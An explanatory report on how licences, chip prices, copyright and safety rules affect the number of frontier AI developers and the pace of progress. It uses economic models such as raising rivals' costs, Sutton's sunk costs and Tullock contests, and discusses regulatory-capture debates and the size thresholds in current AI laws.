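# Higher costs, fewer frontier AI developers, and the pace of AI progress

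## Frontier AI developers and the costs they face

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. As of late 2026, there are about five, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The largest spend tens of billions of dollars a year, mostly on computing power. Scarce electricity, slow building permits, copyright claims, liability for harm and safety rules can all raise these costs. Some people who study the industry expect higher costs to drive out the smaller developers without slowing the leaders. Others expect the leaders to slow down too, because they can afford less computing power or because they face less competition.

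If a licence for frontier work cost every holder $100 million a year, nine months of it would cost the Chinese developer MiniMax $75 million. MiniMax had revenue of $53 million and spent $314 million in the first nine months of 2025, according to figures that the research group Epoch AI drew from the company's stock-market filing. The licence would therefore cost more than MiniMax's revenue and raise its expenses by about 24%. It would add about 1% to the expenses of Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which spent about $9.7 billion in 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate. Anthropic would almost certainly pay and carry on, while MiniMax would have to find new investors, give up on the largest models, or move its work somewhere without the licence.

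A shortage could also raise costs, by making rented AI chips more expensive. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reported that the hourly price rose by roughly 30% in the first months of 2026. Computing made up about 57% of MiniMax's expenses and 70% of Anthropic's. If both firms kept using the same number of chips and paid 30% more for all of them, MiniMax's costs would rise by 17% and Anthropic's by 21%, so the leader would face the larger proportional increase. Anthropic could still pay. Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reported that it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September 2026. But higher chip prices, unlike a flat licence fee, would give it a reason to consider whether each further experiment was worth the price.

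### The developers in late 2026

There is no official list of frontier developers. A workable one starts with chips, because a company needs a great many of them to train the largest models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated the computing capacity of five leading developers at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a standard data-centre chip.

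| Developer | Capacity, in millions of H100s (90% range) | Where the chips come from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Rents from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and others |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Rents from Amazon, Google and others |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Its parent, Meta, plus some rented capacity |
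| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | Mostly its parent's data centres in Memphis |

Test scores give a somewhat narrower picture. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its index of model capability on October 27, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, with Claude Opus 5.5 first at 58 points and Google's best model behind them at 50. Google then released Gemini 4 Carbon, which led the index with 60 in the first week of November, according to *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* (Souissi, 2026). Anthropic retook the lead by the end of the month with a score of 65, according to Artificial Analysis' page *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on a different set of tests. So three companies each led a ranking within weeks of each other.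 Meta is close enough to have topped one of the nine tests in the October index.

Whether Chinese developers are "near" the best level depends on where one draws the line. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 in October, 12 points behind the leader, but it came first of all models in one test of computer work. The gap in revenue is clearer. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

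### What the money buys

Compute, or computing power, is the largest cost. *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that about $9.86 billion of the $17.5 billion Anthropic spent in the third quarter of 2026 went to compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, cites press reports that OpenAI's costs in 2025 came to $34 billion and that close to half of that went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute.

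Developers use their chips for research and development and for inference. Research and development includes the final training of a model and the many experiments before it. Inference is the running of finished models for customers. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between the two in 2025. Z.ai, a Chinese developer about as small as MiniMax, spent $183 million on research compute in the first half of that year and only $9 million on inference. A small lab therefore spends almost all of its computing budget on research and has few customers to help pay for it.

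Staff are the next largest cost after compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $1 billion on staff pay from August to December 2025, compared with $4 billion on inference alone. At Z.ai, staff accounted for 23% of expenses.

Electricity is a smaller part of frontier developers' costs than the public argument about data centres might suggest. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million American homes. Running them at full capacity for a year at an assumed 7 cents per kilowatt-hour would cost about $1.2 billion, plus the cost of cooling. OpenAI's cloud bill for 2025 was $16.3 billion, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). On these rough numbers, doubling the price of electricity would add around a tenth or less to the cost of compute. Being unable to get a grid connection at all is a much worse problem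 for a developer than expensive electricity.

Data used to be nearly free because developers copied it from the web and from books, but that has started to change. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over its use of pirated books. besthub.dev's *Anthropic Files Confidential IPO Prospectus, Targeting a Trillion‑Dollar Valuation* calls the settlement the largest of its kind in American history. The settlement equals about eight days of Anthropic's spending in the third quarter of 2026, or 28 times what MiniMax earned in nine months. Compliance costs (lawyers, auditors, outside testers and reports to regulators) are the hardest to estimate from outside, because Epoch AI's breakdown of these companies' accounts doesn't list them separately.

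### Fixed costs, marginal costs and barriers to entry

A fixed cost is one that a firm must pay to take part at all, however much it produces. The licence in the example above is a fixed cost, and so is the smallest training run that yields a competitive model. A marginal cost is the cost of one more unit of input or output, such as one more hour on an AI chip or one more answer to a customer.

The difference shows up in the average. If a firm has fixed costs F and makes q units at a marginal cost of c each, then

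average cost per unit = F/q + c.

A new licence fee L adds L/q to a firm's average cost, an amount that approaches zero as its output q grows, while a tax of t per unit adds t for every firm. The common claim that regulation favours large firms relies on this difference, and it holds for the part of regulation that is a fixed cost.

In AI development, the same expense can be both a fixed and a marginal cost. Once OpenAI had trained GPT-5, the training bill stayed the same whether a million people used the model or a billion, so it was a fixed cost with respect to sales. But OpenAI chose how large to make the training run and how many experiments to do first, and each further experiment added to the bill. Compute is therefore a marginal cost with respect to the speed of research. More expensive chips raise both the minimum a newcomer must spend to compete and the price of additional research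 for existing developers.

A barrier to entry is a cost or rule that keeps new firms out even when existing firms are earning well. High fixed costs can be a barrier, particularly when they are also sunk, meaning that a firm cannot recover them if it leaves. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* lists "high fixed and sunk costs" among the features of the market for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that frontier developers train. Other barriers have little to do with cost, and Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, identified four chokepoints through which large technology companies could hold back newcomers: computing resources, data, access to models and the distribution of products. Computing is the most complicated of the four. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with chips, own shares in it, buy its models and sell rival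 ones, and Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that these companies might put their own needs first, as Forlini (2026) described in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

Sunk costs also affect firms already doing frontier work. Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure. Roughly $213.8 billion of that still depends on conditions or carries a right to terminate, by 吕's account, but the company would owe much of the rest even if it stopped frontier work now. A one-time charge due before a firm may start therefore keeps newcomers out without pushing out incumbents, while an annual charge can push out incumbents too.

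### Counting the field

Concentration is how far a few firms hold a market. The usual measure is the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared percentage market shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ².

Five equal firms each have a 20% share, so H = 5 × 20² = 2,000. Two equal firms give 2 × 50² = 5,000. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of very many tiny firms scores near 0. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the index rises when shares become more unequal as well as when firms leave.

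The compute estimates above can illustrate the index if these five developers are treated as the whole market and their shares of capacity as market shares. The index is then about 2,220, slightly above the 2,000 for five equal firms. If SpaceXAI, the smallest, left and the others divided its share in proportion to their own, the index would rise to about 2,620. If OpenAI left instead, it would rise to about 2,750, only slightly higher, although OpenAI's exit would surely matter far more to the industry. The index also leaves out firms that could enter soon, and its value depends on whether share is measured by revenue, users or chips.

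### Which measures raise which costs

Policies and shortages that make frontier work dearer differ mainly in what the payment depends on.

| Measure or event | Type of cost | What the payment depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Licence or yearly audit of the company | Fixed | Taking part at all |
| Required tests of each new model | Mostly fixed | The number of models released |
| Data-centre permit | Mostly fixed | The number of sites |
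| Higher power price | Marginal | Every hour that a chip runs |
| Tax on AI chips | Marginal | Every chip bought |
| Copyright | Either | Fixed as a lump-sum settlement, marginal as a royalty per use |
| Liability for harm | Either | Fixed as compulsory minimum insurance, marginal as damages that grow with the number of users |

Costs can be classed as fixed or variable only roughly. A permit is a fixed cost for one site, but a developer that builds twenty sites needs twenty permits. A tax on new chips doesn't apply to those already installed, so it costs a fast-growing lab more, relative to its size, than a lab with a large old fleet. Anthropic's settlement over pirated books depended on what it had copied in the past, and running fewer chips now would not reduce it. A small lab that had copied the same books might face a claim on the same scale with far less money to pay it. Fixed costs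 usually weigh more heavily on small companies, but lawmakers can reverse this by exempting companies below a certain size.

A developer's costs also depend on whether it owns its chips. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, so when rental prices rise, they pay more for any capacity they need beyond their long-term contracts. Companies that rent out chips earn more from the same rise. SpaceX signed deals between May and October 2026 to supply Anthropic with up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029. The OECD expects rising energy costs and supply disruptions to favour the few firms that own their infrastructure over smaller rivals.

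### Costs from outside and costs of scale

Most of the growth in frontier developers' spending has come from their decisions to expand their computing power, not from regulation. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. The company planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times the 2025 amount.

A developer that spends ten times as much on its next model gets a better model, while one that pays a tax gets nothing in return, though the public may benefit if the cost comes from a safety rule. Both kinds of cost increase can squeeze out small labs, but spending more on models speeds up the leaders' progress and a tax slows it. If the number of developers fell during years when models grew larger and capabilities improved quickly, that would therefore be poor evidence that a tax would reduce the number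 of developers without affecting progress.

Some costs fall between these two kinds. Epoch AI named OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause of the 30% rise in chip-hour prices in early 2026, because they were buying so much capacity. The rise was an outside cost for MiniMax or a university laboratory, but the leading developers had largely caused it themselves. They paid more too. Anthropic blamed its operating loss in the third quarter primarily on compute bought under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than its multi-year deals. It could not simply pass the expense on to customers. Nolan notes that lower prices and discounts reduced its revenue growth by about $600 million over the same quarter.

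### Number, pace and care

A rise in costs might change the number of frontier developers, the pace of the leading one, or the care that each takes, and it need not affect all three in the same way. For example, the licence might end MiniMax's work on large models without delaying the next Claude. The chip shortage might make every developer run fewer experiments but put none out of business.

Pace here means how fast the best available AI capabilities improve. Spending is a poor measure of it, because a company that pays 30% more for the same chips learns nothing extra. Anthropic's safety policy contains a more direct measure, a threshold the company would reach when AI-driven research produced two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, in one year. According to 吕, the company told investors that it might reach this threshold soon but had not found that any existing model had reached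 it.

Even in ordinary industries, it is uncertain how the number of firms affects the pace of innovation. Corrigan describes an "inverted-U" in the economic literature, in which some competition pushes firms to innovate, but a great deal of it cuts the profits that pay for research and makes new ideas easier to copy. Losing a competitor could therefore speed up the remaining firms or slow them down, depending on how much competition there was before.

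Taking care means testing models, maintaining security, and being willing to hold back a model that seems unsafe. This takes money and time, so a developer short of both may cut it first. However, some cost increases lead to more care because the extra money pays for it. For example, a rule that requires outside testing makes a model more expensive but also better tested.

A developer is racing if it goes faster, or spends less on safety, than it would if it had no rivals. Nobody can directly observe what it would do without rivals, so the evidence for racing comes from formal models and from what companies say about one another. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the company's October prospectus as a fairly open statement of the problem of racing. In his reading, Anthropic would not slow down on its own, wanted most measures for a slower pace to bind the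 whole industry, and expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to build AI that improves AI.

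## The view that higher costs remove small labs and spare the leaders

Some observers expect a general rise in costs to drive out labs like MiniMax but barely affect OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The leaders could hire the departing labs' researchers, take over their customers and rent the chips they gave up. The best models would then improve at least as fast as before, and a measure meant to slow AI would only reduce the number of companies building it.

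People with different politics accept the first half of this view, that higher costs hurt small firms most. In *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape*, Chilson (2025) told a House subcommittee that legal, administrative and technical compliance costs fall hardest on small and new firms. Chilson works for the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, and drew on the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that established firms use political influence to obtain rules that keep competitors out. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in startups, complains in *Who Regulates AI?* that a patchwork of state laws makes it harder for startups to keep up with larger companies. State legislatures had about 1,100 AI bills before them in 2025, though the law scholar Kevin Frazier, a guest in the same discussion, thought the vast majority were narrow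 and dealt with local matters. The complaint is about the few that govern how developers build their models.

Critics of large technology companies start from a similar premise. Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, thinks it is no accident that the industry settled on very large models while cloud companies dominated its labs. Those companies can afford such models more easily than smaller competitors can, according to the AI Now Institute's *What if tech execs don't really need all these data centers*.

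But Chilson and Andreessen Horowitz expect heavy regulation to reduce innovation across the industry, including among the leaders. The argument that the leaders would keep their pace comes mostly from economic theory.

### Raising rivals' costs

A large firm that wants to get rid of a small one can sell below cost until the small one fails. This is called predatory pricing, and it is expensive because the large firm sells more and so loses more than the small one. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) describes a cheaper method. The large firm can raise its rivals' costs, for example by lobbying for a product standard that it already meets. It doesn't need more money than its rivals to do this, and its profits rise at once, because rivals with higher costs produce less even if they stay in the market.

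Salop and Scheffman list research races among the ways a firm can raise its rivals' costs, along with government regulation, exclusive contracts and advertising. If the most efficient firm spends more, its less efficient rivals must spend more still to match it. The efficient firm's extra spending can pay for itself by weakening them, even if it brings in no new customers.

Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small firms that take the market price as given. A cost increase helps the dominant firm if it pushes the price up by more than it pushes up that firm's own average cost. The condition is

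ΔMC / ΔAC > 1 + ε / [(1 − σ) × εₛ],

where ΔMC is the rise in the small firms' marginal cost, ΔAC the rise in the dominant firm's average cost, and σ the dominant firm's market share. The other two terms are elasticities: ε is the percentage by which demand falls when the price rises by 1%, and εₛ is the percentage by which the small firms' output rises. If the dominant firm has half the market and both elasticities are 1, the right-hand side is 3. A rule that adds $1 to the dominant firm's cost per unit must then add more than $3 to its rivals' before it pays. If buyers hardly react to price, anything above $1 will do.

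A case from the aluminium industry would pass this test easily. *Exclusion and Antitrust* recounts that in 1914 the producer Alcoa allegedly paid electric utilities to withhold power from its rivals. Alcoa bought no electricity under these contracts, so they cut off its rivals' supply without raising its own power bill. Buying up AI chips is a harder way to hurt rivals, because it can also raise the buyer's own costs. *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1987) analyses firms that deliberately buy too much of an input to make it more expensive for others. But the rise in chip rents in early 2026, which OpenAI and Anthropic probably caused, made their own computing more expensive too. The strategy could work only for a company that had already fixed the price of most of its chips in long contracts. Nothing public indicates that either company bought chips in order to harm smaller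 labs.

The formula doesn't apply to a flat licence fee, because the fee doesn't change the small firms' marginal cost. Small firms that stay in the market have no reason to produce less, so the dominant firm gains only if others leave.

### Sunk costs that grow with the market

Small labs might also disappear without regulation or a plan to exclude them. The economist John Sutton gave the standard explanation in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), which compared twenty food and drink industries in six countries. In some of these industries, such as salt and sugar, a firm's main sunk cost is a plant of efficient size. That cost doesn't depend on how many people buy the product, so a larger market has room for more firms.

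In a simple version of Sutton's theory, n equal firms in a market of size S each earn S/n² before fixed costs. If each firm must pay a sunk cost F to enter, at most √(S/F) firms can cover that cost. With F = 4, a market of size 100 supports five firms, and a market of size 400 supports ten.

The result changes when firms can attract more customers by sinking more money into activities such as advertising or research. A larger market makes it worth spending more to outdo rivals, so F rises with S. If the market grows from 100 to 400 and the spending needed to keep up grows from 4 to 16, there is still room for only five firms. Sutton called these sunk costs endogenous because competition between the firms determines them. They explain why some very large consumer markets have only a few big brands.

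Frontier AI resembles the second kind of industry. A better model wins customers, training it costs a lot upfront, and developers spend more as they expect the market to grow. The minimum spending needed to compete therefore rises without anyone imposing it.

Sutton's theory supports the prediction that small labs will struggle, but it suggests that regulation is a minor cause. In his model, the cost of setting up has less and less effect on the number of firms as the market becomes very large, because firms spend far more on competing. A $100 million licence would equal 0.2% of OpenAI's planned spending on compute in 2026. A lab without the money for that licence probably can't afford the next generation of training runs.

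### A contest with entry

A small model shows how costs might affect both the number of developers and their effort. Suppose that n equal firms compete for a prize worth V, such as the profits from having the best model. Each firm i chooses an amount of research effort xᵢ, which costs c per unit, and pays a fixed cost F to take part. Its chance of winning is its share of the total effort X, a rule that Gordon Tullock introduced to economics in 1980. Its expected profit is therefore

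V × xᵢ/X − c × xᵢ − F.

The firm adds effort until one more unit brings in exactly what it costs:

V × (X − xᵢ)/X² = c.

Since the firms are equal, X = n × xᵢ. Substituting this and solving gives each firm's spending on research:

c × xᵢ = V(n − 1)/n².

Each firm wins V/n on average and has V/n² left after paying for its research, so its profit after the fixed cost is V/n² − F. Firms enter as long as this profit isn't negative, so at most √(V/F) of them take part. This limit has the same form as Sutton's, with the prize in place of the size of the market.

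With V = 100, the results for different numbers of firms are as follows.

| Firms | Highest F that they can all cover | Research spending per firm | Total research spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 16 | 80 |
| 4 | 6.25 | 18.75 | 75 |
| 3 | 11.1 | 22.2 | 66.7 |
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 50 |

Suppose a licence raises each firm's fixed cost, F, from 4 to 11. Two of the five firms leave. The remaining three each raise their research spending by 39%, from 16 to 22.2, because with fewer rivals an extra unit of effort improves a firm's odds by more. Total research spending still falls by a sixth, from 80 to 66.7. Total spending including fixed costs hardly changes, from 100 to 99.7, but a third of it now goes on fixed costs instead of a fifth.

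If c doubles because chips and researchers become twice as expensive, each firm still spends 16 but gets half as much research for it. No firm leaves, because V/n² and F haven't changed. In this model, a licence reduces the number of firms, while a compute tax reduces their effort, although real developers may respond less sharply to the price of compute.

In the model, the surviving firms can also gain from a higher fixed cost. *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015) proved that a firm can profit from raising every firm's fixed costs, including its own, if the increase is just enough to exclude a rival. This holds if profit per firm is convex in the number of firms, meaning that each further exit adds more to the survivors' profits than the last one did. V/n² is convex in this way. In the example, all five firms break even at F = 4. If F rises to 6.3, three remain and earn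 about 4.8 each. At 11.2, only two remain, and they earn 13.8 each. A firm that could choose F would keep raising it until no rivals remained.

The same increase can also bring the survivors almost nothing. At F = 11, the three remaining firms each make a profit of only 0.1, because the higher fee offsets what they gained from the two exits. A lobbyist for the leaders would therefore need to know fairly precisely how much the smaller labs could afford. Hviid and Olczak's proof also requires rivals to believe that the firm behind the increase will stay in the market. That condition is easier to meet in AI, because the leaders have already committed to years of spending.

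### The total or the best lab

As the licence reduced the number of firms from five to three, the leader's research grew by 39%. The licence has therefore sped up AI progress if the pace depends on the best lab's research, but slowed it if the pace depends on the total across all labs.

The combined work of all labs matters more than the best lab's work when labs learn from one another, and less when they keep their results secret and repeat the same experiments. Labs learn from one another when researchers change jobs, when papers and published models reveal methods, and when a rival's product at least shows that something is possible.

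Suppose that a unit of a rival's research advances the leading lab by a fraction k of what a unit of its own research does. The leader then benefits from the equivalent of 16 + 64k units of its own research with five firms, and 22.2 + 44.4k with three. These are equal when k is about 0.32, so losing two firms speeds up the leader if it gains less than about a third as much from rivals' research as from its own, and slows it down if it gains more. The threshold would be lower, at about 0.14, for a move from three firms to two.

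Spending may be the wrong measure of what a small lab contributes, however. Chilson points out that ChatGPT surprised the largest technology companies, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek later did something similar with unusually efficient algorithms. A lab with a tiny budget might matter to the whole field if it tries a neglected method. Corrigan says more generally that competition encourages startups to release disruptive products and pushes established firms to improve. If small labs' ideas matter a great deal, removing those labs could slow the leaders some years later, when they would otherwise have been copying the ideas.

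### Where the model breaks

Real developers are far from equal, so the exit of small labs matters less in either direction. Suppose that two leaders pay 1 for each unit of research effort and three smaller labs pay 1.2, perhaps because their chips are worse. With V still 100, each leader's effort is 20.4 and each small lab's is 10.2. At a fixed cost of 2, the small labs just about break even. If the fixed cost rises to 7, all three leave and each leader's effort rises by 22%, to 25. The exit of a lab as small as MiniMax would presumably change the leaders' behaviour much less.

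The higher fee changes the leaders' profits much more than their effort. Each leader's profit rises from 6.2 to 18, so the leaders would have good reason to lobby for the higher fee even if it hardly altered their research.

The contest model also assumes that a firm can borrow whatever it wants to spend, and dropping this assumption can reverse the result. If investors will give each of the five equal firms only 20, then at F = 4 each has 16 left for research, which is what it wanted to spend anyway. At F = 11 each has only 9, but since its rivals are in the same position, it still wins a fifth of the time and still breaks even. No firm needs to leave, and research falls by 44% at every lab, including the best one.

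A licence fee would not put Anthropic in this position, given its cash and credit, but rules that delay the release of new models might come closer. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), argued that developers recover much of a frontier model's cost in the first few months after its release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. Each week of delay cuts into that period, which labs that don't work at the frontier don't have. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), the venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky called such delays "hugely bearish" for investors. If investors value the leaders less, the leaders can raise less money for the next model.

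Finally, the prize may grow when firms leave. Hviid and Olczak note that in most markets an additional firm divides the profits further and also reduces them through tougher competition. Fewer AI developers could charge higher prices, so V would be larger with three developers than with five. If V rose 20%, from 100 to 120, the three firms would each spend 26.7 on research, or 80 in total, the same as the original five. Anthropic's recent price cuts suggest there is some profit to regain, but nobody knows how much.

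### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. The leading AI developers have opened themselves to accusations of it by asking for regulation. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for mandatory testing of advanced models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). In September he argued for slowing AI development.

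David Sacks, who was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and still chairs the president's council of science advisers, told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were free to slow down without anyone's help. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he objected to what they wanted in return, which was an exemption from antitrust law, "so you can form a cartel", and an approval process that would replace product liability. When Amodei published a more detailed plan for frontier labs in November, Sacks called it "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026).

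Sacks's preference for liability fits the theory quite well. A small lab must pay for an entire approval process before it has any customers, while damages are a smaller burden for a newcomer with few users.

Karpf (2026) raises a similar worry in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, although he wants more regulation of AI companies and agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and he doubts that the industry should police itself.

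The fact that a company would gain from a rule doesn't prove that the rule is bad, or that the company's stated reason for it is false. The charge that leading labs back rules to exclude smaller ones is easier to check against the text of a proposal. A leader with that aim would want a flat cost that applied to every smaller lab.

### Rules that bind only large developers

The main AI safety laws put their heaviest duties on developers above a certain size, measured by revenue or by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. These laws therefore do not fit the view that higher costs remove small labs and spare the leaders.

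| Law | Developers that have the heaviest duties |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (2025) | More than 10²⁶ operations for a model, and revenue above $500 million in the previous year |
| New York's RAISE Act (signed in 2025, later amended) | Essentially the same as in California |
| EU AI Act (2024) | More than 10²⁵ operations for a model, whatever the revenue |

MiniMax's revenue is far below the California and New York thresholds. Amodei also proposes a threshold in his June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He would require outside testing only of frontier models above a certain amount of compute, according to ypyl's summary, *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026).

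A threshold that exempts small labs reverses the effect of a fixed cost on the leaders' profits. In the example with two leaders and three small labs, a fixed cost of 7 for every firm removed the small labs and nearly tripled the leaders' profits. If only the leaders must pay 7, all five firms stay, each leader's profit falls from 6.2 to 1.2, and no firm's research effort changes.

A rule that makes each unit of the leaders' research more expensive has a larger effect. Suppose it raises their cost from 1 to 1.2, the same as the small labs'. The leaders' effort then falls by 35%, from 20.4 to 13.3, while the small labs' effort rises from 10.2 to 13.3. Total effort drops by only 7%. A delay that reduced the value of winning by a sixth for the leaders alone would have the same effect on everyone's effort. If the pace of progress depends on the best lab, this kind of rule slows progress considerably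 without driving any lab out.

The laws now in force are too mild to exclude startups or slow the leading labs. SB 53 mainly requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. Anthropic spent that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The fear of the first effect and the hope for the second therefore concern rules that legislators have not yet written.

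How well a threshold protects small labs also depends on where it is set. An H100 chip can perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million, and one of 10²⁵ would cost $14 million. Z.ai spent more than ten times that smaller amount on research compute in half a year. The European threshold of 10²⁵ operations can therefore cover labs far smaller than the leaders. Chilson, citing Epoch AI, counted eleven developers that had produced models at the level of GPT-4 in 2024, and training on that scale takes more than 10²⁵ operations. As chips improve, a fixed number of operations costs less each year, so the same threshold covers smaller and smaller companies.

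A revenue threshold avoids this problem, but it might lead a growing lab to keep its revenue below $500 million or sell itself to a larger company, because all the heavier duties apply in the year after its revenue passes that level. A threshold therefore helps new labs start more than it helps one grow into a sixth frontier developer.

The companies may also influence which developers the rules cover. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a framework for regulating frontier AI. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the framework described preemption, the replacement of state laws by a federal one, in far more detail than it defined its thresholds. Preemption would take effect quickly and would relieve large and small developers of many state rules. The framework largely left policymakers to work out the thresholds, which would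 determine how many smaller labs had to comply with the new federal rules.

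## The view that cheap imitation keeps the field open

A small lab could survive a rise in costs if it never had to match the leaders' spending. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, argue that AI already works roughly like this. They accept that training the world's best model is enormously expensive, but argue that a "fast follower" can match it some months later for a fraction of the cost. If they are right, the leaders can't keep the market to themselves for long, however much they spend.

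### The case against a natural monopoly

Goldstein, a philosopher, and Salib, a law professor, were answering the legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman, who think that AI may be a natural monopoly. This is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, the condition is

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

for every way of dividing the output between two firms. AI might meet it because of its high fixed costs and low marginal costs.

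Goldstein and Salib reply that the cost of training is small compared with the market. They mention speculation that GPT-5 cost about $1 billion to train, while forecasts of OpenAI's revenue for 2025 exceeded $13 billion. This comparison leaves out the experiments that come before a final training run. Research and development, including those experiments, accounted for roughly $8 billion, about half of OpenAI's cloud bill that year.

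Their main argument is about how quickly that cost falls for everyone else. Researchers find better algorithms all the time, and Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level halves every eight months. Capability also grows only slowly with compute, as a power law:

performance = k × Cᵃ,

where C is now the compute used in training, k is a constant and a is a small number. Goldstein and Salib say that doubling performance takes several orders of magnitude more compute. If it takes 1,000 times as much, a is about 0.1, and a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute gets 79% of the leader's performance.

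Goldstein and Salib use DeepSeek as their example. GPT-4, the best model of 2023, cost more than $100 million to train. DeepSeek reported in late 2024 that it had trained a better model, V3, for just over $5 million. Critics objected that this figure leaves out the cost of the research behind V3. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's work for about $5 million. That is a good answer for a developer that only wants to copy V3, but one that wants to stay six months behind the frontier must keep paying for research on the next model.

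People who hold this view also doubt that having many users protects the leaders. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. This depends more on well-designed problems than on user data. And in 2017 Google looked like the obvious monopolist because it had invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, yet OpenAI and Anthropic overtook it. But entry was much cheaper then; the computing for GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020.

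### Old capabilities and new ones

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish two effects of technical progress. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given amount of money buys a better model each year, which helps the largest spenders too.

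In the power law above, a tenfold gain in efficiency raises every lab's performance by 26%. The lab with a tenth of the leader's compute now matches the leader's old model, but still reaches only 79% of the new model's performance. More people can therefore build what was once the best model, but the same few companies discover new capabilities first.

Pilz and colleagues wrote that followers could catch up completely if useful performance had a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and better ones now add almost nothing. General-purpose AI doesn't seem to be near such a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues expected the largest developers to extend their lead as long as they increased their spending faster than others.

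### The evidence on "secret sauce"

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured how much of a model's performance comes from compute and how much from better methods. They collected the training compute of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, along with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They then fitted the equation

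ln[y/(1 − y)] = β₀ + β × log₁₀C + δ + ν + ε,

where y is the model's score and C its training compute. The term δ depends on when the model came out, so it captures progress that all developers share. The term ν depends on who made it, and captures the "secret sauce", a developer's own lasting advantage. Whatever remains, ε, is particular to the model.

Shared progress between 2023 and late 2024 had the same effect as a 7.5-fold increase in compute. Differences between developers were larger. The most efficient developer got as much from its compute as small developers would from about 60 times more.

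These gains were greatest for modest capabilities. The researchers looked at the smallest models that scored at least 15% after a correction for guessing, a level models had reached by January 2023. The compute required fell 50-fold among major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when the researchers included small ones, which shows that small developers can greatly reduce the compute needed for old capabilities.

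At the frontier, Mertens and colleagues found the opposite. The top score rose from 30% for Meta's Llama 2 70B to 85% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, while training compute grew about 5,000-fold. The extra compute alone would have raised the score even further, but GPT-4.5 was rather inefficient for its size. Overall, they attribute 80–90% of frontier performance to compute. Their results support Goldstein and Salib on older capabilities, but suggest that a small lab is unlikely to take the lead through better methods alone.

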